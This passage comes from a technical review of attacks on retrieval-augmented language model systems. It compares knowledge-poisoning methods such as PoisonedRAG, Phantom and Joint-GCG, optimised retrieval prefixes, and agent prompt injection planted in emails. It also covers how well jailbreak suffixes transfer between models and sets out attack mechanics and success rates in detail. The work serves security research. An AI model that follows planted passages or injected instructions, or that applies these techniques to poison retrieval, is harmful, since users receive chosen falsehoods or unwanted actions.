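Dinh Ho and colleagues kept the passage fixed and optimised tokens toward a chosen false answer, but the passage already stated that answer. When 20 optimised tokens were added to the end of the passage, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters accepted the falsehood in 88% to 100% of cases where they had previously resisted it. The tokens made the models rely more on the passage, whereas an attack on a correct passage needs to make them rely on it less. The researchers didn't test correct passages that contradict a model's outdated belief.

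They did try their method on 26 true passages that agreed with the models' existing knowledge, using one suffix per model that was optimised to work across many passages. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B kept their answers on all 26. Gemma-2-9B kept its answer on 16 and produced fragments of its own text on the other 10. Optimised tokens therefore don't automatically make a model depart from a true passage, but these suffixes weren't optimised to do so.

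A different comparison seems at first to supply the missing evidence. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PIDP-Attack*, combine text added to a question with passages planted in the document store. The attacker wants the system to give the wrong answer to a question of the attacker's own, whatever the user asked. In their example, the system should name Michael Bay as the director of *Inception*. An attack succeeds if the chosen string appears in the reply. Their comparison with other methods includes these average success rates:

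| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| GCG | 3.1% |
| Their added text, without planted passages | 45.8% |
| GGPP | 82.9% |
| Their full attack | 98.1% |

The comparison that reports an 82.9% success rate for GGPP lists it as a method that steers retrieval, so the correct passage may have been missing from the prompt when the attack succeeded. The 82.9% therefore doesn't show that a prefix can override a correct passage. GCG, which the comparison lists as not steering retrieval, has a success rate of 3.1%. This is weak evidence that optimised tokens rarely force a chosen answer on their own, because it is a single average and the result depends heavily on how long the search runs and which model it uses.

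An attack that adds text without planting passages is relevant here because it leaves the document store clean. The text consists of an ordinary instruction and the attacker's question, and creating it doesn't require gradients. Wang and colleagues observe that generators often ignore such an instruction when the prompt contains harmless passages, which makes the success rate unstable.

*Counterfeit Answers* (2025) describes a similar attack with images, in which optimised changes to the picture of a document make a model give preset answers to questions about it. These answers were again mostly evasions, such as "No Answer" and "Try later", but the paper argues that the method extends to any string, including false amounts of money. Unlike tokens, pixels can change by small amounts, so success with images doesn't show that a search over tokens would succeed.

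Prefixes that make a model give a chosen wrong answer despite having the right passage probably exist for at least some questions on small open models. GCG can force exact strings from chat models, and Yao and colleagues obtained chosen false statements when there was no passage. Unrestricted word swaps also made two small models fail on nearly every question with the passage in the prompt. These results don't reliably show how often a prefix would produce a specific falsehood that neither the passage nor the model's training supports.

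An experiment on this would also need to compare the optimised prefix with a plain false claim written into the question. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models frequently shift toward an answer that the question asserts, whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's own belief. When the prompt also included a contradicting claim from an apparently reliable source, the models gave the source's answer more often than the user's. A retrieved passage plays a similar role, so a plain false claim would probably fail most of the time but sometimes succeed. The gradient search adds something only if its prefixes succeed more often than the plain claim does.

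## What changes when the optimised text sits in a document?

Experiments with passages planted in the document store have measured how often optimised tokens lead to a chosen false answer, and how much of the attack's success depends on the optimisation. The experiments with prefixes did not settle either question. Each planted passage starts with the optimised tokens, followed by the false claim, for example that Ernst won his Nobel Prize for sandwich compounds.

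Putting the optimised text in a document leaves the retrieval problem almost the same. GGPP searches for tokens a that raise cos(E(a ⊕ q), E(t)), the similarity between the altered question a ⊕ q and an existing passage t, where E gives a text's embedding. If the tokens go in a planted passage p, the search raises cos(E(q), E(a ⊕ p)) instead.

The generator is much easier to steer when the optimised text sits in a document, because the false answer is already in the prompt and the tokens only have to make the model prefer the passage containing it to the others. A prefix that overrides a correct passage has to make the model produce the false answer with no passage to support it.

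### Getting a lie retrieved

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set two conditions for the attack to succeed. The retriever must return the planted passage for the chosen question, and the generator must produce the chosen answer when given that passage. They had GPT-4 write a false passage of about 30 words that met the generation condition, then put extra text in front of it so that the retriever would return it.

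In the black-box version of the attack, the extra text is a copy of the question. In the white-box version, a HotFlip search starts from the question and swaps tokens to bring the passage's embedding closer to the question's. The researchers planted five passages for each of 100 questions per dataset, in stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. The system retrieved five passages for each question. The table shows how often the model PaLM 2 gave the chosen false answer.

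| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| False passage only | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| Question, then false passage | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Optimised tokens, then false passage | 97% | 94% | 90% |

The gradient search produced no more false answers than copying the question did, although it slightly raised the share of retrieved passages that were planted, from 96% to 100% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 94% on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, the false passages worked every time even without the gradient search.

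Five planted passages can fill the whole prompt, leaving no room for a correct one. The attack succeeded 93% to 100% of the time when all five retrieved passages were false. When only one was false, it succeeded 35% to 54% of the time, depending on the dataset and the version of the attack. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* concludes that PoisonedRAG is effective only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. That may be slightly too strong, since a single false passage often worked, although the other four may not all have contained the correct answer.

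### Adding tokens for the generator

A single planted passage therefore often needs to be more persuasive. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) added a second gradient search aimed at the generator. Its planted passage contains tokens for the retriever, tokens for the generator and a plain instruction, such as to write a negative reply about a company. The passage targets every question that contains a chosen trigger word, such as "Xbox".

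The tokens optimised for the retriever come first. A HotFlip search chooses them to raise the passage's similarity to questions with the trigger word and lower its similarity to the same questions without it. This takes far more text than a prefix for one question. With 32 tokens, the passage missed the top five results for 82% of the test questions containing "Xbox", and with 128 it missed for 4%. Repeating the trigger word alone never got the passage into the top five.

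The tokens aimed at the generator come from a variant of GCG that, like GGPP, changes several tokens at once. Chaudhari and colleagues measured how often the model gave the biased reply with and without these tokens, using 25 questions for each of three trigger words.

| Generator | Instruction only | With 16 optimised tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 17–68% | 81–89% |
| Gemma-7B | 40–51% | 83–84% |

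Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B didn't need the tokens, because they followed the plain instruction for 80% to 96% of questions. The gradient search made a large difference only on models that resisted the instruction. These replies were biased opinions rather than false answers to factual questions.

When a passage is optimised for one model after the other, the tokens that steer the generator also change the passage's embedding and can push it out of the top k. LIAR, another method from 2024, alternates between the two models to try to reduce this problem. Wang and colleagues, who compared it with Joint-GCG, say it still gives each model a fixed block of tokens and a fixed number of search steps.

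Their results show how serious the drawback can be. When they used GCG on the generator alone, the attack's 72% success rate against Llama 3 on Natural Questions matched the share of questions for which the planted passage reached the top five. Most of the failures therefore probably occurred because the passage wasn't retrieved.

### How Joint-GCG combines two gradients

Joint-GCG, from June 2025, searches for tokens that work against the retriever and the generator at once. Each model's gradient can be written as a table with a row for every position in the optimised text and a column for every token in that model's vocabulary. The two tables don't match because the models have different vocabularies and split the same text into tokens differently. Wang and colleagues convert the retriever's table to the generator's format in two steps.

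The first conversion translates the retriever's gradient scores into the generator's vocabulary. A small neural network, trained on the tokens that both models share, maps the generator's token embeddings into the retriever's embedding space. A least-squares fit then expresses each retriever token as a weighted mixture of generator tokens. If a retriever token is roughly 0.7 of one generator token and 0.3 of another, its gradient score contributes to theirs in those proportions. Preparing the conversion takes about two hours on one graphics processor, and the attacker can reuse it for every attack on the same pair of models.

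The other conversion aligns the positions using characters. Suppose the retriever splits "sandwich" into "sand" and "wich", with gradient scores of −2 and −1 for some replacement token, while the generator splits it into "san" and "dwich". Each character gets the score of its retriever token, and each generator token gets the average of its characters' scores. So "san" gets −2, and "dwich", with one character at −2 and four at −1, gets −1.2.

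With both tables in the same format, Joint-GCG adds them:

G = (1 − α) · G_gen + α · G_ret

G_gen is the generator's gradient, G_ret is the converted gradient of the retriever, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on how securely the planted passage ranks:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), where D = (s_p − s₀) / g

Here s_p is the planted passage's similarity to the question, s₀ is the best genuine passage's similarity, and g is the average gap between neighbouring passages in the ranking. If g is 0.02, a planted passage that leads by 0.04 has a D of 2 and an α of 0.88, while one that trails by 0.04 has a D of −2 and an α of 0.12.

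As printed, the formula gives the retriever most of the weight when the planted passage is safely ahead and little when it is behind, which is the reverse of what one would expect. Wang and colleagues write that the weight is meant to keep retrieval from getting worse during the search, so the printed formula may have a sign error. They report that the adaptive weight did at least as well as any fixed weight they tried.

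Each round also tests real candidates, as in GCG, and scores them by a weighted combination of the retriever's loss and the generator's. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, using Contriever as the retriever. The averages here cover three datasets and two generators.

| Version | Average answer success |
|---|---|
| Full Joint-GCG | 95.6% |
| Without the retriever's gradient | 94.6% |
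| Without the retriever's loss when choosing candidates | 92.3% |
| GCG on the generator alone | 85.0% |

The converted gradient is the most elaborate part of the method, but it adds only one percentage point if the search already measures how each candidate affects retrieval. Whether the search considers the retriever matters much more than how it does so.

### What the tokens add to the lie

The main experiment used 100 questions from each of three datasets, with Contriever and BGE as retrievers and Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B as generators. For each question, Wang and colleagues planted one passage, and the system retrieved five. The planted passage came from PoisonedRAG, which puts a copy of the question before the false text, and Joint-GCG added 32 optimised tokens at the start. They judged success by string matching.

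The paper also gives the success rate of the same passage without optimisation. This control shows how often a plausible lie and a copied question succeed by themselves. The fourth column is a second estimate of this rate, derived from other figures in the paper.

| Retriever and dataset | Generator | Control, as printed | Control, as implied | Joint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, MS MARCO | Llama 3 | 51% | 57% | 94.0% |
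| Contriever, MS MARCO | Qwen2 | 49% | 55% | 96.3% |
| Contriever, Natural Questions | Llama 3 | 50% | 59% | 92.0% |
| Contriever, Natural Questions | Qwen2 | 34% | 59% | 95.0% |
| Contriever, HotpotQA | Llama 3 | 59% | 57% | 97.3% |
| Contriever, HotpotQA | Qwen2 | 60% | 76% | 99.0% |
| BGE, MS MARCO | Llama 3 | 31% | 44% | 87.0% |
| BGE, MS MARCO | Qwen2 | 27% | 44% | 92.0% |
| BGE, Natural Questions | Llama 3 | 39% | 45% | 93.0% |
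| BGE, Natural Questions | Qwen2 | 31% | 56% | 97.7% |
| BGE, HotpotQA | Llama 3 | 46% | 51% | 99.0% |
| BGE, HotpotQA | Qwen2 | 46% | 62% | 99.0% |

The implied control comes from the success rates that the paper gives in brackets, which cover only the questions where the unoptimised passage failed. For Contriever, Natural Questions and Llama 3, these rates are 41.5% for GCG, 73.2% for LIAR and 82.9% for Joint-GCG. They match 17, 30 and 34 successes out of 41, which suggests that the unoptimised passage failed on 41 of the 100 questions, giving an implied control of 59% rather than the printed 50%. Where more than one number of failed questions fits the bracketed rates, the table uses the one that gives the lowest control.

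The bracketed figures and the printed control can't both be right. With Qwen2 on the same questions, a control of 34% leaves 66 failures. The bracketed figure has Joint-GCG succeeding on 87.8% of those, or 58. Even if it kept all 34 original successes, the total would be 92%, not the reported 95%. By the same calculation, a control of 59% gives exactly 95%.

The search begins with a row of exclamation marks in front of the passage, so the bracketed figures may be based on failures of the passage with these marks, while the printed control may be for the passage without them. The control is also inconsistent elsewhere in the paper. For Contriever, MS MARCO and Qwen2, it is 49% in the tables but 54% in the text on defences, which is close to the implied 55%.

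Averaged over the 12 combinations, the control succeeds 44% of the time by the printed figures and 55% by the implied ones, while Joint-GCG succeeds 95% of the time. The lie and the copied question therefore account for about half of the success, and the gradient search adds roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. Either estimate is a substantial effect, and much clearer evidence that optimisation helps than anything available for prefixes.

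String matching probably inflates all of these rates a little. Wang and colleagues support its use by citing a comparison by Zou, Geng and colleagues, in which human judges counted fewer successes than string matching did in eight of ten cases, lowering the rate by up to 8 points. Sometimes a false passage set its claim "in an alternate universe", and GPT-4 repeated the claim, then gave the correct answer for the real universe.

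Joint-GCG's lead over LIAR is less certain than its lead over the control. With Contriever, Joint-GCG was ahead by 4 points on average after 64 rounds. But LIAR divides its rounds between the two models, and when Wang and colleagues gave it 128, the gap shrank to less than 1 point. LIAR was then ahead on Natural Questions with Llama 3, 94% to 92%.

### Outweighing the correct passages

The tokens help with both retrieval and generation, but how much they help with each depends on the retriever. On MS MARCO, BGE returned the unoptimised passage for 70% of questions and the optimised one for 99%, so some of the gain came from retrieval. Contriever already returned the unoptimised passage for 98% of questions, so nearly all of the gain with that retriever must come from a change in how the generator uses the passage.

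In the paper's published example, the model is asked which county Belmont, California, is in. Two of the genuine passages in the prompt correctly place it in San Mateo County. The planted passage contains the false claim that a reorganisation of the state's counties moved Belmont to Alameda County, and the model answers "Alameda".

The model gave the chosen false answer even though the correct passage was also in the prompt. Unlike a prefix, however, this attack included a passage that stated the false answer. The example doesn't include the same model's reply to the unoptimised passage, so the false statement might have been enough without the optimisation.

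The attack's effect depends heavily on knowing the other retrieved passages. During the search, Joint-GCG puts the passages the system actually retrieves into the prompt and looks for tokens that work alongside them. Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who can't see these passages. They ran the search with ten substitute passages per question, written by GPT-4o-mini, then tested the result in the real system on MS MARCO.

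| Retriever and generator | Control, as printed | Control, as implied | Search with substitutes | Search with real passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama 3 | 51% | 57% | 62.0% | 94.0% |
| Contriever, Qwen2 | 49% | 55% | 58.0% | 96.3% |
| BGE, Llama 3 | 31% | 44% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| BGE, Qwen2 | 27% | 44% | 36.7% | 92.0% |

The tokens still added 9 to 11 points over the printed control. They added at most 5 points over the implied control, and with BGE the attack did slightly worse than that control. Wang and colleagues call the results with substitutes commendable, but most of the benefit of optimisation had disappeared.

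Retrieval held up better, with BGE still returning the optimised passage for 84% to 89% of questions, up from 70%. The retriever compares the planted passage with the question directly, so the other passages don't affect its similarity score. The generator reads all five passages together, so tokens that override one set of passages may fail with another. A prefix optimised against a particular correct passage could well be just as sensitive to changes in the prompt.

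### Retrieval under ordinary questions

Joint-GCG starts from a passage that already contains the question, so the retriever finds it easily. Many other attacks plant an instruction unrelated to the topic, and tests of these attacks often assume that the instruction reaches the prompt. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2026) tested that assumption on 100 ordinary questions from each of 11 standard document collections, with one planted text per question.

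The text was an instruction for the model to answer "Yes" to every question. Without added tokens, it did not reach the top five in any collection. The researchers optimised a short prefix for the text without gradients, using the cross-entropy method. This method draws many random token sequences, scores each by how similar the altered text is to the question, and makes the tokens in the best sequences more likely in the next draw.

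| Collection | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medical) | 94.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Natural Questions | 7.0% | 48.8% | 98.6% |
| MS MARCO | 7.9% | 35.3% | 74.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 28.4% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

The attack's success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. The size of the collection made no visible difference. FEVER has 5.4 million documents, and ten tokens still got the planted text into the top five for 99.8% of its questions.

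An attacker who plants a text can keep moving it toward the question until it is closer than the genuine documents. GGPP is probably more sensitive to the size of the document store, because its prefix can't move the target passage.

A false passage on the right topic is much easier to retrieve than an unrelated instruction. The full version of the paper repeats PoisonedRAG's test with Contriever as the retriever, Llama-2-7B as the generator, and one planted passage instead of five. Each cell shows how often the passage reached the top five results, then how often the model gave the chosen false answer.

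| Text in front of the false passage | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% / 31% | 46% / 32% | 100% / 66% |
| A copy of the question | 99% / 58% | 97% / 61% | 100% / 64% |
| 1 optimised token | 86% / 50% | 76% / 44% | 100% / 64% |
| 2 optimised tokens | 100% / 58% | 86% / 52% | 100% / 66% |
| 5 optimised tokens | 100% / 54% | 99% / 46% | 100% / 61% |

On Natural Questions, two optimised tokens worked as well as copying the whole question. But once the retriever returned the passage nearly every time, adding tokens didn't raise the share of false answers, which stayed between about 45% and 65%. Chang and colleagues optimised only for retrieval, and their results resemble those of Joint-GCG's control. This supports the view that Joint-GCG's further gain comes mainly from tokens aimed at the generator.

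A model doesn't always follow an instruction that reaches its prompt. Across the open models and collections that Chang and colleagues tested, the instruction to answer "Yes" worked about 65% of the time on average, with individual results from 10% to 100%. These results are weaker than their conclusion that nearly any language model can be reliably hijacked once the planted text reaches the top results.

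The optimised text usually failed to steer more capable models. In a test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini acted as agents that answered a user's questions by searching a collection of real emails. The planted email with ten optimised tokens reached the top five search results in at least 98% of cases, even though the agents often reworded the question before searching. GPT-4o answered "Yes" only 2% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini never did. Adding a copy of the question raised these rates to 16% and 4%.

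Other instructions were more successful. In 80% of trials, a planted email led a system of several cooperating agents based on GPT-4o to run a harmful script. A system that resists being steered toward a chosen answer may therefore still be vulnerable to other attacks through the same route. All of these tests used retrieval by embeddings alone, and Chang and colleagues leave open how well the attack would work against systems that also match keywords or re-rank the results with another model.

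## Do prefixes made on one model work on another?

The GGPP paper reports working prefixes for four models, each found with a new search on that model. These results show that the method works on several models if an attacker can rerun it on each one. The paper doesn't test whether prefixes transfer, for example whether one found on Mistral-7B also works on Qwen-7B without further search.

Transfer matters most to attackers who can't get a system's weights, because it would let them search for a prefix on a freely downloadable model and use it against a private one. Retrievers and generators need separate tests, because a text used on models it wasn't made on may redirect the retriever but have no effect on the generator. The closest evidence on both comes from text planted in documents, not from prefixes added to questions.

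### Eight retrievers under direct attack

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* gives the broadest comparison of retrievers. The researchers sorted training questions into 50 groups and used HotFlip to write one 50-token document for each group. They added these documents to collections of millions of passages and tested the attack on questions that had not been used to write the documents. An attack succeeded if at least one planted document reached the top 20. The table shows the results when the attacker had each retriever's weights.

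| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contriever is an easy target partly because it ranks passages by dot product, which depends on an embedding's length as well as its direction. Suppose a question's embedding is (1, 0), a genuine passage's is (0.9, 0.3) and a planted passage's is (2, 3). The planted passage scores higher by dot product (2 versus 0.9) but lower by cosine similarity (0.55 versus 0.95). The other seven retrievers use cosine similarity, so lengthening an embedding doesn't help an attacker against them.

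Nobody has explained GTE's resistance. GTE uses two-way attention, unlike most retrievers built on language models, but converting a small Qwen3 model to two-way attention and fine-tuning it did not consistently make it more robust. Larger models may be more resistant. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded on 25.1% of questions with Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model and on 11.0% with the 8-billion-parameter version.

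This attack is harder than GGPP because each document has to be retrieved for questions the attacker hasn't seen. GTE's 0% result therefore doesn't show that GTE would resist a prefix written for one known question.

### The same documents on another retriever

The researchers then tested each set of 50 documents, unchanged, on the other seven retrievers. The success rate stayed below 1% for every pairing on all three datasets, even when Contriever was the retriever under attack.

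Some of these pairings are weak evidence about transfer because the attack had already failed on its own model. On MS MARCO, the documents written for Qwen3, Linq, GTE and ReasonIR succeeded less than 1% of the time on the retriever they were written for. Contriever's documents were very successful on Contriever itself, but part of that success may have come from embeddings with large norms, an advantage that would disappear on the other retrievers.

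The best evidence on transfer comes from BGE-M3 and Linq, which both use cosine similarity. On HotpotQA, documents made on BGE-M3 worked on 55.0% of questions when tested on the same model, and those made on Linq worked on 43.8%. On other models, both sets worked on fewer than 1% of questions.

A likely reason is that training leads different retrievers to embed meaningful text similarly, but not nonsense. Any good retriever has to place a question about Ernst near a passage about Ernst, but nothing in training requires two retrievers to put the same string of fragments in the same place. Wang and Yu cite work by Jha and colleagues that found a common geometry in the embeddings of different models. That geometry may not help a prefix transfer, because Jha and colleagues needed a learned mapping to get from one model's space to another's, and a prefix reaches the second model without one.

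Different tokenizers add another obstacle, because a fragment that was one token during the search may become three on the second model.

These tests cover only direct transfer. An attacker who can query the target could also train a surrogate model to imitate it, then run the prefix search on the surrogate. The researchers consider this an open threat but did not test it, because a poor surrogate would make the target look safer than it is.

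### Passages that already contain the question

In the Joint-GCG experiments, Wang and colleagues optimised passages for one retriever, Contriever or BGE, and tested them on the other. Between 80% and 100% still reached the top five results. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but each passage also contained a copy of the question and a false statement on the same subject, which helps a passage rank highly with almost any retriever.

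Two controls show how much the optimised tokens added. One is the passage before optimisation, and the other is a passage with tokens that GCG optimised for the generator alone. All figures are for 100 MS MARCO questions. One column is for searches that used Llama 3 as the generator, and the other is for searches that used Qwen2.

| Retriever tested | Passage | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
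| Contriever | Not optimised | 98% | 98% |
| Contriever | Optimised for the generator only | 96% | 96% |
| Contriever | Optimised on BGE | 96% | 100% |
| Contriever | Optimised on Contriever | 100% | 100% |
| BGE | Not optimised | 70% | 70% |
| BGE | Optimised for the generator only | 74% | 73% |
| BGE | Optimised on Contriever | 87% | 80% |
| BGE | Optimised on BGE | 99% | 99% |

On Contriever, nearly every passage reached the top five anyway, so the 96% and 100% are not evidence of transfer. BGE left more room for improvement, and there the tokens optimised on Contriever beat the unoptimised passage by 10 to 17 percentage points and the generator-only tokens by 7 to 13. Some of the effect probably did transfer, but much less than one would infer from the 96% and 100%.

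A GGPP attack depends more on its optimized tokens than a Joint-GCG attack does. In Joint-GCG, the copied question makes the planted passage more similar to the user's question, so the passage still has a good chance of being retrieved if the tokens lose their effect on a new retriever. In GGPP, the user's question favors the original passage and the prefix has to overcome that, so the attack fails if its tokens stop working.

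### Pushing a text away

An attack may transfer better when it only has to make a text look less related to a subject. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, tried to hide documents from retrievers by appending ten tokens to each. The attacker in their tests knew neither the users' questions nor the retriever.

Their search used an ordinary language model, Qwen1.5-4B, in place of the unknown retriever. A language model first wrote sample questions about the document. The search then alternated between changing the sample questions to bring them closer to the document and changing the ten tokens to move the document away from the closest question. This moves the document away from a range of questions instead of a single wording.

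The table compares seven retrievers on the same altered documents, using four sets of difficult questions. It shows average recall, the share of relevant documents that reached the top 50.

| Retriever | Original documents | With ten added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2% | 37.5% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 35.4% |
| Jina-Embeddings-v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% |
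| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 41.9% | 39.9% |
| Granite-Embedding-R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% |

Recall fell on all seven models, though the drop on Qwen3-Embedding was negligible. The largest drop, 6.7 percentage points, was on a model from the same family as the one used to search for the prefixes. Ordinary GCG lowered recall on that model by only 1.8 points, even though the researchers gave it the real question.

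Li, Cao and colleagues attribute the transfer to how retrievers group texts by subject. On Qwen1.5-7B, for example, texts on chemical engineering had cosine similarities of 0.67 to 0.90 with one another and at most 0.58 with texts on 23 other subjects. Other retrievers form similar groups, so added tokens that push a document out of its group on one model may well do the same on another, and it doesn't matter where the document ends up.

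An attacker who wants to promote a document has to move it to a particular place, which is a much narrower goal. The researchers tried this by reversing their method for a randomly chosen document unrelated to the questions. Its recall rose from about 0.2% to 0.6%. They consider this a sign that promotion is possible, but the document still almost never appeared.

Ordinary changes to questions show the same contrast. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, replacing one word of an MS MARCO question with an automatically chosen synonym lowered ranking quality by 22% to 27% across the retrievers tested. The substitution required no search or access to a model, but it also gave no control over which passage replaced the right one.

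GGPP has to push the correct passage out of the retrieved results and bring the target passage in. If prefixes behave like these documents, a GGPP prefix used on a retriever it wasn't made for would be more likely to remove the passage on Ernst than to bring in the one on Fischer. The attack would then cause wrong answers, but the attacker couldn't control which ones.

### From one generator to another

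Wang and colleagues also tested whether their passages could steer a different generator. They kept BGE as the retriever, swapped Llama 3 and Qwen2, and measured how often the model gave the chosen false answer on MS MARCO.

| Generator tested | Not optimised | Optimised on the other generator | Optimised on the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 31% | 41% | 87% |
| Qwen2 | 27% | 41% | 92% |

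By these figures, about a fifth of the gain from optimisation remained when the prefixes were used on another model. That may be an overestimate, because the paper's other figures imply a higher control of about 44%, and the transferred tokens added nothing compared with that.

Passages from the older methods did no better. LIAR's passages reached 41% on Llama 3 and 35% on Qwen2, and passages made by running GCG on the generator alone reached 29% and 33%.

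On GPT-4o, Joint-GCG's tokens raised the success rate by 2 percentage points. With 100 questions, that is two more false answers, which could easily be due to chance. The paper's introduction mentions a rate of up to 57% on unseen models, but its discussion of the results gives no transfer rate above 41%.

The weak result isn't surprising, because Joint-GCG's tokens had already lost most of their effect when only the surrounding passages changed, and changing the model is a harder test.

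### Transfer within a model family

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran a larger test of transfer between generators in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They tested agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email, by planting instructions in emails, files and other content that an agent reads during a task. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the planted instruction, for example by sending a message to the attacker. A reply that merely promised to do it didn't count.

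The researchers used GCG to optimise 15 tokens before the instruction and 15 after it on Qwen3-4B. Some of these texts targeted a single task, while others had to work across 18 combinations of user tasks and planted instructions. The researchers then tested the texts that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models.

| Model tested | Optimised for one task | Optimised for many tasks |
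|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used for the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The attack kept much of its effect within the Qwen family, even on a model almost 60 times as large, but very little outside it. Models in one family typically share a tokenizer and much of their training, which probably explains the difference. An attacker who knows which family a system uses may therefore be able to search for prefixes on a small model from that family.

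Selecting only texts that had already worked raises these rates. Across all 80 combinations of tasks in the main experiment, GCG succeeded on Qwen3-4B only 23.0% of the time for one task and 24.1% for many tasks. The selection is still realistic, because an attacker could also test each text privately and discard the failures.

The rates within the Qwen family may also include successes that the optimised tokens didn't cause. A plain instruction without those tokens worked on Qwen3-4B about 25% of the time in tasks involving the messaging service Slack and about 20% of the time in banking tasks, though it almost never worked in the other two settings. The transfer comparison didn't test a plain instruction on the larger Qwen models.

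Texts optimised for many tasks lost less of their effect on Qwen3-32B than texts optimised for a single task. Optimising over varied prompts makes a text less dependent on the details of any one prompt, which may also make it less dependent on one model. GGPP optimises each prefix for a single question, so it would miss this benefit.

The goal in this test was to make models carry out an instruction rather than give a false answer, and each text stated the instruction in plain words. A prefix that has to override a correct passage without stating the false answer would probably transfer less well. The commercial models tested date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to those offered in late 2026.

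### A shared direction for refusal

Prefixes and suffixes that make chat models comply with harmful requests have often transferred between models. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. On each of four open models, they used GCG to generate 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then recorded which suffixes also worked on other requests.

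Their explanation uses a model's refusal direction, which they calculate by subtracting the model's average internal vector for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones. Earlier research found that adding this vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

Suffixes were more likely to work on other requests if they moved the internal vector strongly against this direction. Ball and colleagues measure this as:

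push = (a · v) − (a′ · v)

Here v is the refusal direction, a is the vector for the request alone and a′ is the vector with the suffix added. If v is (1, 0), a is (3, 1) and a′ is (0.5, 2), the push is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The suffix also moves the vector by 1 at right angles to v. Such sideways shifts mattered less than the push, and their effect varied between models.

Requests that activated the refusal direction only weakly to begin with were also easier to attack. Similarity between two requests predicted transfer poorly, accounting for at most 4.8% of the variation in success even when the researchers measured it with the model's own internal vectors.

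Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes made on Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 was harder to attack, so a suffix that could overcome its refusals may have been more than strong enough for Qwen 2.5.

This explanation doesn't directly apply to chosen false answers. Models refuse harmful requests on many different subjects, so a suffix that suppresses refusal can work on all of them. The answers "sandwich compounds" and "Barry Diller" share no comparable direction. A prefix for either answer has to raise the probability of particular words, and another model may represent those words and the relevant facts quite differently.

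Abstention may be an exception. A reply such as "Unable to answer" is the same for every question, and a model might represent the decision to abstain in one direction, as with refusal. If so, a prefix that makes a system withhold answers could transfer better than one that makes it give a chosen wrong answer. Ball and colleagues studied only harmful requests, so this is a guess.

### Readable text transfers better

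An attacker can also write text whose meaning any model can process, instead of nonsense. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write such passages. Given a question and a false answer, the model returns a short, fluent false text for the attacker to hide in a document.

During training, the model receives a reward for each text it writes. The reward increases if:

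- the text shares words with the question
- several different embedding models place the text close to the question
- another language model gives the false answer after reading the text
- the text still works when the question's wording changes
- the text reads naturally

Averaging over several embedding models is important for transfer because a prefix that works on only one of them gets a low average score. The training models stand in for the target system's unknown retriever and generator. Hu, Jiang and colleagues report no noticeable loss of effect on systems with unknown configurations. Under realistic conditions, Confundo caused chosen false answers up to 1.68 times as often as earlier attacks.

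The earlier attacks worked less well on real systems for two reasons. Many systems split long documents into chunks, which can cut an optimised passage in half. Users also phrase questions in their own way, and even slight rewording could halve the effect of existing attacks. A prefix avoids the splitting because it arrives with the question, but changes in wording can still weaken it.

Fluency alone wasn't enough, since the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote mostly ineffective passages before training and very effective ones afterwards. Hofer and colleagues found a similar limit with TAP, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting an instruction and another scores the results. Texts written to look like an urgent system message often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt but largely failed on GPT-5. The few texts that worked on GPT-5 instead fitted in with the user's existing task.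 Even when TAP searched directly against GPT-5, it succeeded less than 5% of the time.

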